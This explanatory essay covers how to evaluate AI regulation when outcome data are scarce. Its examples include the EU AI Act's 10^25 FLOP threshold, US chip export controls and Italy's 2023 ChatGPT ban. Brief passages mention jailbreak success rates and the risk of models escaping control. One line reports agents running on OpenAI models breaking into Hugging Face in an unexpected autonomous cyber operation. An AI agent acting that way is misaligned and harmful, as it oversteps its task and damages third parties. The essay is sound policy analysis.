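# How to evaluate AI regulation when outcome data are scarce

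## Why the effects of AI rules are hard to observe

Evaluating AI regulation means trying to find out whether laws and other binding conditions on AI achieve what legislators intended. In older fields, evaluators can usually count the outcome that matters. Road-safety researchers have deaths per kilometre driven, and drug regulators have reports of side effects from millions of prescriptions. Evaluators of AI rules have little comparable data. The main rules date from 2022 or later, the strictest apply to a small number of companies, and some are meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. Governments have therefore relied largely on indirect evidence when deciding which rules to pass, tighten or repeal.

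A governance measure is any law, rule or binding condition of this kind. Its outcome is the result it is meant to change, usually some harm. Outcome differs from compliance because a company can fully obey a rule while the harm continues.

### Three levers

Governments have mostly used three kinds of measure. One is the compute threshold, which places extra duties on a model or its developer once training has used more than a set amount of computation. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT) carries "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, then assess and mitigate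 the risks. Researchers dispute how well the 10^25 figure identifies dangerous models, and the Commission may revise it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* sets out its new powers, which include demanding information, requesting access to a model for testing, requiring mitigation, fining a provider up to 3% of its global turnover and having a model withdrawn from the market. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information later in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a press report that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response.

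A deployment rule governs whether, where or under what conditions a company may offer or use an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans. Eight of the bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, took effect in February 2025. The ninth applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who have not consented, such as "nudification" apps. The amendments that added this ban also delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

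An export control restricts the sale of listed goods to certain countries or firms. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) interprets the policy as an attempt to degrade China's advanced computing capabilities. In late 2026, the United States still bars sales of its most advanced chips to China but considers applications to export some older ones case by case. Another rule, effective 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another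 listed country, more than a set amount of computing power.

### From rule to harm

Each of these measures can reduce harm only through a series of steps. Companies or states have to comply with the rule, compliance has to change what they do, that change has to lower a risk, and the lower risk has to lead, over time, to less harm.

| Step | EU compute threshold | EU ban on sexual-imagery systems | US chip controls |
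|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Provider notifies the Commission and documents its risk assessment | Provider withdraws the system or blocks the function | Seller applies for a licence or stops shipping |
| Changed behaviour | More testing, later or narrower releases | Fewer people make such images with AI | Chinese developers train models with less computing power |
| Lower risk | Models are less likely to assist an attack or escape control | Any given person is less likely to become a target | Weaker or later military and cyber capabilities |
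| Less harm | Fewer or smaller catastrophes | Fewer victims | Smaller losses in conflicts that may never come |

Most of the available data concern compliance and behaviour, the top two rows. Compliance produces documents. Help Net Security reports that more than 180 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 AI companies received formal requests because they had not published summaries of their training data. Behaviour is harder to see, though parts of it are public. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a published framework for testing and controlling their most capable models, more than double the number at the start of that year.

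The lower rows of the table contain fewer figures. The same update has one series that comes close to measuring risk, the share of attacks using specially written inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers report that this share has been falling, but attackers who have ten tries still succeed about half the time. The share is a proxy for risk. It measures how easily a determined user can get past a safeguard, but not how many people try, what they do afterwards, or whether any law contributed to the improvement. The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

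A good result at one step may not lead to a good result at the next. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how, after the United States barred sales of its best chips to China, companies there could no longer buy them lawfully but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysian or Singaporean data centres. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Nikkei Asia, cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Judging the controls by chip shipments to China alone would have overstated their effect on the computing power available to Chinese developers. The institute's estimate is an outside projection, since nobody publishes the true figure.

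### The missing comparison

To say that a rule worked is to compare the world that has the rule with a world that is the same in every other respect and lacks it. What would have happened without the measure is the counterfactual. If Y stands for the outcome, say the number of serious incidents in a year, then

effect of the measure = Y(with) − Y(without)

where both terms refer to the same companies over the same period. Only one of the two ever happens. Europe in 2026 has the AI Act, so an observer could in principle count Y(with), but more data about Europe in 2026 will never supply Y(without). Evaluators have to estimate it from something else: the same place at an earlier date, a similar place without the rule, or a model or expert judgement of what would have occurred. An error in that substitute passes straight into the estimated effect.

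Nvidia's recent sales to China show how hard it is to know what would have happened without a rule. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the company, the leading supplier of AI chips, sold China $2.4 billion of data-centre products from its older Hopper generation, all under US licence. In November it announced that it was no longer shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. American policy may not explain the halt, since Washington had approved the sales and Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. Beijing had been limiting imports of the H200, a Hopper chip, to favour domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Without American controls, sales might have been many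 times larger, or Beijing might have blocked the chips sooner.

The number of company safety frameworks has the same weakness. It more than doubled in 2025, the year the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. But 16 developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, so some of the increase would surely have happened without the Act, and the count can't be used to work out how much.

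### Why the data are scarce

The effects of AI rules are hard to observe partly because few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch. Doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts wrote or advised on. A study of 12 developers has at most 12 observations, and fewer in each group once it separates those that follow a rule from those that do not. Comparing the groups can also mislead. Most large providers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A comparison of signatories with Meta would rest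 on a single non-signatory and be open to selection bias, because whatever led Meta not to sign may also affect how it handles risk. Nor would it isolate the effect of the Act, which binds Meta whether it signs the code or not.

Severe harms are also rare, and the hope is that some, such as a loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack, will never happen. More frequent harms, such as fraud and abusive imagery, have many victims, but Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

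AI laws are also new, and governments rewrite them often. The chip controls have changed repeatedly since 2022. In October 2023, BIS changed the technical test for a restricted chip so that buyers could not get round it with larger numbers of smaller chips (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but within months said it would not enforce it. In January 2026, it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and added the controls on remote access. A study that treats the export controls over these four years as a single policy therefore averages the effects of several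 different measures, some of which lasted barely a year.

The date a rule took effect can be in doubt. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden supplying remote computing to Chinese companies since 2023, although much of the industry had evidently assumed otherwise. A before-and-after comparison needs a start date, and the regulator and the firms would give different ones.

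Developers disclose only part of what they know about their training data, the problems that came up during development and their models' results in internal tests. They also run internal models more capable than any that outsiders can examine. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security. Enforcement does not always make more information public. The Commission, for example, has not named the advanced developers to which it sent its first safety questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories want stricter enforcement, but their complaint also matters to a neutral evaluator, because self-declared data can show an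 improvement when only the declarations have improved.

AI rules often leave no unaffected group that could serve as a control, like the placebo group in a clinical trial. The EU's AI Act covers providers that place a model on the European market, wherever they are headquartered, and the large developers sell much the same models everywhere. If the Act leads a developer to test a model more thoroughly, users in Japan and Brazil also get the better-tested model, so a comparison between Europe and Japan will show no difference even if the effect is large.

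The chip controls undermine the comparison group in another way, by shifting demand to other countries. As controls on exports to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of chip importers. A researcher who treated these countries as unaffected would count the displaced demand twice, as a fall in China and as a rise among its neighbours, and would overstate the effect.

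Firms also adapt before a rule is enforced. The AI Act gave providers of general-purpose models a year between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement in August 2026. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers signed the Code of Practice and began to implement it during that year, and the AI Office held technical discussions with them about their risk assessments. The Commission remarks that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". If an evaluator found identical company practices in July and September 2026, the law might have had no effect, or it might have had nearly all of its effect by July. A 2024 baseline, from before firms began to prepare, avoids this ambiguity but leaves more time for other things to change.

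The technology is the most important of those other things. Bengio and colleagues observe that the capabilities of the best systems improve month by month, while major legislation takes years to draft and put into effect. Some changes affect the rules directly. For example, developers can now improve results by letting a model use more computation when it answers a question, which a threshold based on training computation does not measure. Other changes affect the outcome the evaluator wants to count. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares calls this the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. If such incidents become more common after August 2026, the reason may be more capable models or better reporting, and the Act could still have made each model safer than it would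 otherwise have been.

### What a clean record can show

It is tempting to treat the absence of a catastrophe as evidence that the rules are adequate. Statisticians have a simple way of working out how much such a record can bear, the rule of three. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5% and solve:

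(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound because, if the true probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be less than 5%.

If ten developers are observed for three years and none causes a catastrophe, the record covers 30 developer-years. The 95% upper bound on the risk is then 3/30, or about 10% per developer per year (9.5% without the approximation). A risk that high would be alarming, because ten developers would have roughly a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year, yet three years without one cannot rule it out. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or three decades for ten developers. The bound is the highest risk that the record cannot rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk, and other evidence may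 well point to a much lower figure.

Detecting the effect of a law is harder still, even if the law is very successful. If the risk of catastrophe is 2% per developer per year without regulation and a new law halves it, the chance of no catastrophe in 30 developer-years (ten developers for three years) rises from about 55% to 74%. That outcome is therefore only about 1.4 times as probable if the law works as if it does nothing, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. An evaluator who began with even odds that the law works should, after three years without a catastrophe, be about 58% confident that it does.

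These calculations also overstate how informative the data are, because they assume independent trials. Bengio and colleagues point to signs that separately developed models process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities, so a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat several. A developer's results are also likely to be similar from one year to the next, since it keeps much of its staff and many of its methods. When trials are correlated in these ways, 30 developer-years contain less information than 30 independent trials. In the extreme case, in which all ten developers are safe or unsafe together in any year, there are only three trials and the upper bound rises to 63% a year. The calculations further assume that p is constant. If risk grows with capability, safe years with weaker models give little assurance about stronger ones.

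### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues conclude in their 2026 report, the fullest international review of the subject, that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". Because there is little incident reporting and monitoring, they write, it is hard to tell how far current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. In their November 2025 update, which covers safeguards and institutional frameworks in more detail, they found that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between uses. Most of the governance frameworks they examined dated from 2025 and were too new to show whether they would achieve their safety aims. Time alone will not fix another problem they identified, the lack of shared metrics for judging how safeguards perform in practice.

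Both documents predate the Commission's enforcement powers, and the 2026 report draws on research published before December 2025. Much of what they assess is voluntary company practice. Their conclusions therefore apply to the testing, monitoring and safeguards that laws such as the AI Act require or encourage, not directly to the laws themselves. But if experts cannot say how much risk a safety test removes, they cannot say how much a law removes by requiring one. Uncertain effectiveness is different from demonstrated failure, and the update does credit safeguards with reducing specific vulnerabilities.

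The 2026 report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. The report makes no policy recommendations, and people still disagree about how much evidence governments should require before acting.

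### Statistical and case-based inference

Evaluators with limited data rely on two forms of reasoning. Statistical inference uses many units, such as firms, countries or months, to estimate a measure's average effect. It requires enough units for chance differences to even out, including some that were not subject to the measure. Case-based inference uses one or a few units to trace how the measure led to the result. Evaluators test rival explanations by looking for the traces each should have left, such as the date of a decision, an internal memo or a cancelled order. A statistical study of the chip controls might estimate how much they reduced Chinese developers' computing power on average. A case study might examine why one developer trained its latest model on rented chips in Malaysia, and whether it would have bought its own had the law allowed.

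Statistical studies can measure the size of an average effect but may leave its cause unclear, while a well-documented case study can establish a cause but not how large the effect is or whether the cause operates elsewhere. The small number of developers and the lack of an untreated group do the most damage to statistical studies. Confidentiality is the greater obstacle for case studies, since the most revealing evidence tends to be in company files. Frequent amendments disrupt a statistical series but can help a case study, because officials usually have to explain why they are changing a rule. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, it said the aim was to stop buyers from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). This is fair evidence that the regulator thought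 buyers were getting around its earlier rules, but it doesn't show how much computing power they had obtained that way.

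## What counts of models and computing power show about thresholds

Researchers can count the models that a compute threshold covers using only estimates of each model's training compute. They need no control group or data on harm, so they could study these thresholds before any regulator had enforced one. Such counts are now part of a dispute over whether the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is set at the right level.

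### Estimating training compute

A dense model uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on every piece of text. For such a model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4.

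Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just below the EU line. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it subject to the extra duties. The model crosses the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by a research institute that tracks AI trends, assumes that they achieve between 20% and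 60% of their top speed. For 10,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips running for 30 days, that range gives between 5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would cross the EU line at 40% of top speed but not at 35%.

A developer with complete records can therefore still get two answers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. The formula puts the model with 15 trillion tokens 10% below the threshold, but if the hardware method gave 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be 1.06 × 10^25, which is above it. Erben and colleagues point out that such errors are small when regulators set thresholds a factor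 of ten apart. This is true for most models, but when a model is close to a threshold, the error can determine which side it falls on.

There is also disagreement about which computations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a very large body of text. Recital 111 of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning (later training on smaller, selected data) and the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model's parameters or depends on the model's current state, but would leave out computation used for datasets that a developer could reuse elsewhere. The choice used to make little difference to the total: Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. But they cite an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a model that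 reasons step by step before answering, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training. At that share, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would total about 1.1 × 10^25.

### Counting models above the line

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list has 33 entries and runs to mid-2025, so the current total is certainly higher. Epoch compiled it by checking recent releases from developers with enough chips, the top of the main benchmark rankings, and the most popular large models on Hugging Face. It counted each large training run once, leaving out later variants of the same model.

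Many developers publish neither their token counts nor their chip use, so Epoch AI estimates their models' compute from benchmark scores. On each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute it knows and reads off the compute that would match the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. It checked the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the threshold.

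The method does not work for every model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 score higher because they compute more when they answer, so their scores are not a reliable guide to training compute. Video models share no common benchmarks, so Epoch AI judged them by user preferences and their developers' computing resources. Epoch AI labelled nine of the 33 entries "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". Eight of the speculative entries have no figure. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. Including them all would raise the count to 55.

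The odds for a single model can be worked out roughly. Assume that errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, and that nothing else is known about the model. An average error of a factor of 2.2 then gives these probabilities:

| Outside estimate (FLOP) | Chance that the true figure is above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 24% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 46% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 57% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 76% |
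| 5 × 10^25 | 95% |

Of the 25 listed models with a compute estimate, 12 fall between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four of these estimates are high-precision, so the table is too pessimistic about them. Others depend on judgement. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model with that much reported compute.

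Unlike a regulator that can demand a developer's records, an outside evaluator usually has to rely on benchmark scores, and should treat 33 as the middle of a wide range.

### Forecasts of the count

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. It first estimated the size of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the year's other models would be distributed below that run as they had been in the past, and counted those above 10^26 FLOP. Its three scenarios vary the investment, the total number of models and the number close in size to the largest run.

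| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Epoch AI draws an 80% interval around each scenario that covers only uncertainty in chip price-performance, the length of training runs and the way compute is distributed across models. Nobody has attached probabilities to the scenarios, so the range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval. Using the distribution of model sizes from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the counts by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI reports that the approach did fairly well when tested on past data, even five years ahead.

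The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a record, and it doesn't account for any effect of regulation on what developers build. If developers keep their models below a threshold to avoid regulation, the forecast will be too high.

The bottom row of the table matters for the design of a rule. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a few models at first and hundreds by 2030 in the median scenario. A threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest known training run would cover about 11 new models in 2030. Erben and colleagues list such a moving threshold among their options, but a developer planning a training run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the model was finished.

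### The threshold as a screening test

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a compute threshold as an "initial filter". This is like a medical screening test, a simple check that selects some people for a more thorough one. The false positive rate is the share of models posing no large-scale danger that the threshold flags, and the false negative rate is the share of models posing such a danger that it misses.

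Neither rate can be computed from counts of models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025. If 33 of them were above 10^25, roughly 290 were not. Here are two invented situations that fit those totals equally well:

| | Few dangerous models | Many dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models above the line | 3 of 33 | 30 of 33 |
| Dangerous models below the line | 0 of 290 | 30 of 290 |
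| False positive rate | 30/320 = 9% | 3/263 = 1% |
| False negative rate | 0/3 = 0% | 30/60 = 50% |

In the left-hand column, the threshold catches every dangerous model but also burdens 30 harmless ones, whereas in the right-hand column it rarely flags a harmless model but misses half the dangerous ones. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator would have to test models both above and below the threshold, using a measure of risk that does not depend on compute. Testing only the models above the threshold would fill in the first row of the table but not the second.

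Capability tests could show how well compute predicts the AI Act's stated target, which is models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. By that standard, GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, was a true positive in 2023 and would be a false positive today. But capability is not the same as risk, and Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between the two as poorly understood.

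### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk.

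Their argument for using compute anyway is mostly practical. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions such as protection against theft. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold keeps small firms out of scope. On their 2024 assumptions, renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. Capability tests and risk assessments are better guides to danger, but they are slow and expensive, and mostly can't be done until the model exists.

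They conclude only that crossing the line should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. The AI Act partly follows this design, although it also attaches duties to assess and reduce risk. It has ways to correct both kinds of error. A provider above the line can contest the classification with evidence about its model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk.

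### Objections

The AI researcher Sara Hooker challenged compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, she doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she misjudges the role of the threshold and does not accurately describe the laws that use one. But they also cite her when they call compute a "very crude proxy", so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether a crude measure is good enough for a first stage. That depends largely on how many dangerous models it misses, which nobody knows.

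Better training methods are one reason to expect compute thresholds to miss more models. Epoch AI reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 every year, or about 6 to 150 over three years. A capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would then take 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end and less than 10^23 at the fast end, well below the threshold in either case. Heim and Koessler answer that the change is gradual, so regulators have time to adjust. Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use the saved compute to train larger models, so the most advanced ones remain above the threshold. Both replies work if the purpose is to identify the leading models of the day, but they work less well if it is to catch every model that can, say, help someone build a weapon, because developers a few years behind will reach the same capability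 with much less compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model benefits from computing power that may not appear in its own total. Erben and colleagues would count the larger model's computation when the small model learns directly from its outputs during training, but not when the developer uses a standard dataset that others could reuse. They also cite research on a related technique, fine-tuning small models on high-quality synthetic data, in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics with only about 2% more compute. Previously, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. However, Erben and colleagues note that small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects. This is somewhat reassuring about general-purpose systems, but a particular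 misuse may require only a narrow skill.

Inference, the computation done when a model is used, is harder to deal with because the threshold does not count it. Techniques that developers apply after pre-training cause a similar problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The example model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one with 4.5 × 10^25 or more. Heim and Koessler recommend testing models with these techniques applied at the second stage. But a model below the threshold does not reach that stage unless the Commission designates it, and the Commission would first have to suspect a problem. Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, although they still consider compute the best measure available before deployment.

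### Looking for avoidance

A threshold may also change what developers build. Some might stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the extra duties. Statisticians look for this with a bunching test, which economists use on tax thresholds. They plot the number of cases at each level, fit a smooth curve to the points away from the threshold, and compare that curve with the actual counts near the threshold. Avoidance should produce a surplus of cases just below the threshold and a shortfall just above it.

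The test needs far more models than exist. Suppose researchers know the exact compute of 40 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. About two should fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 by chance. Five or more would fall there about 5% of the time, so researchers would need to see at least six for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Now suppose avoidance is complete, so the two models that would have landed just above 10^25 move into that range. The expected number rises from two to four, but the chance of seeing six or more is only about 21%, so the test would miss the avoidance about four times out of five. With 400 models, it would detect complete avoidance more than 95% of the time.

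Uncertain estimates make the test much weaker still. If outside estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, only about 9% of the models that are actually in that narrow band will have an estimate inside it, and the surplus will be too spread out to see. Estimates based on benchmark scores are also biased. A developer that stays below the threshold by training more efficiently will get higher scores for its compute, so these estimates will tend to place its model above the threshold.

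A surplus would not prove avoidance either. Developers might favour a certain size because of their budgets or the capacity of their computing clusters. Meta reported that its video model Movie Gen took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, but we can't tell why from that figure alone. A careful study would check whether the surplus appeared only after the EU settled on its threshold, and whether a similar surplus appeared at other round numbers where no rule applies.

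Developers planning runs just above a threshold are probably more likely to avoid it than those far above. Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute is an unattractive way to escape a rule because it makes the model worse. To stay below 10^25 FLOP, a company planning a run of 10^26 would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute, while one planning 1.2 × 10^25 would give up only a sixth. Erben and colleagues expect subtler responses, such as training methods that satisfy the official definition of compute but defeat its purpose. For a developer close to the threshold, evidence from individual cases would be more useful than a histogram. Companies plan large runs in detail, and a training plan cut from 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, with an email giving the AI Act as the reason, would be stronger evidence of avoidance than any statistical test on 40 models.

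### The dispute over the EU line

Article 51 of the AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

Most of the known proposals would raise the threshold, for different reasons. France and Germany wanted to lighten the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way to rebut the classification. Independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice also asked for a higher threshold and many more staff for the AI Office (MLex, *Experts call for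 regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and that a regulator can properly examine perhaps the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested reviewing the figure twice a year.

More efficient training algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover every model above a given level of capability. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that any reduction would greatly increase the number of models to assess. Society may also learn to cope with a capability that was once dangerous, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. The dispute is therefore partly about what the threshold is for, which can't be settled by counting models or measuring computing power.

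Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would leave only two of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list above it: xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both listed models from Mistral, the leading French developer, would fall below it. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so growth in compute would offset the higher threshold in about 18 months.

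The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. An internal note seen by MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In June it appointed a panel of 60 independent experts whose work includes classifying models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The amendments that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the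 timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

These counts help a regulator estimate which developers a rule reaches, how many assessments it will require and how soon a fixed threshold will overwhelm the staff. They cannot show that the rule reduces risk. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, most of the models on Epoch AI's list would no longer be covered, but they would be just as dangerous as before. Evidence of an effect has to come from changes in what developers and users do once a rule applies to them.

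## Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment

In spring 2023, OpenAI abruptly blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in response to an order from the country's privacy regulator, while people in neighbouring countries kept their access. This made the block a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects some people but not others who are comparable. Several teams used it to estimate how losing ChatGPT affected programmers, listed companies and financial analysts. They disagree about the size of the effects and about whether the ban harmed or helped inexperienced programmers.

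### The order and the block

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces Italy's ban to a security fault. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT after discovering that some users could see other people's chat histories and personal information. It repaired the fault, but on 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to the leak and also held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

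OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking Italian internet addresses. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini complained that many companies and start-ups relied on ChatGPT for work. Within a week OpenAI was preparing to offer remedies, and observers widely expected access to return, although nobody had set a date. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

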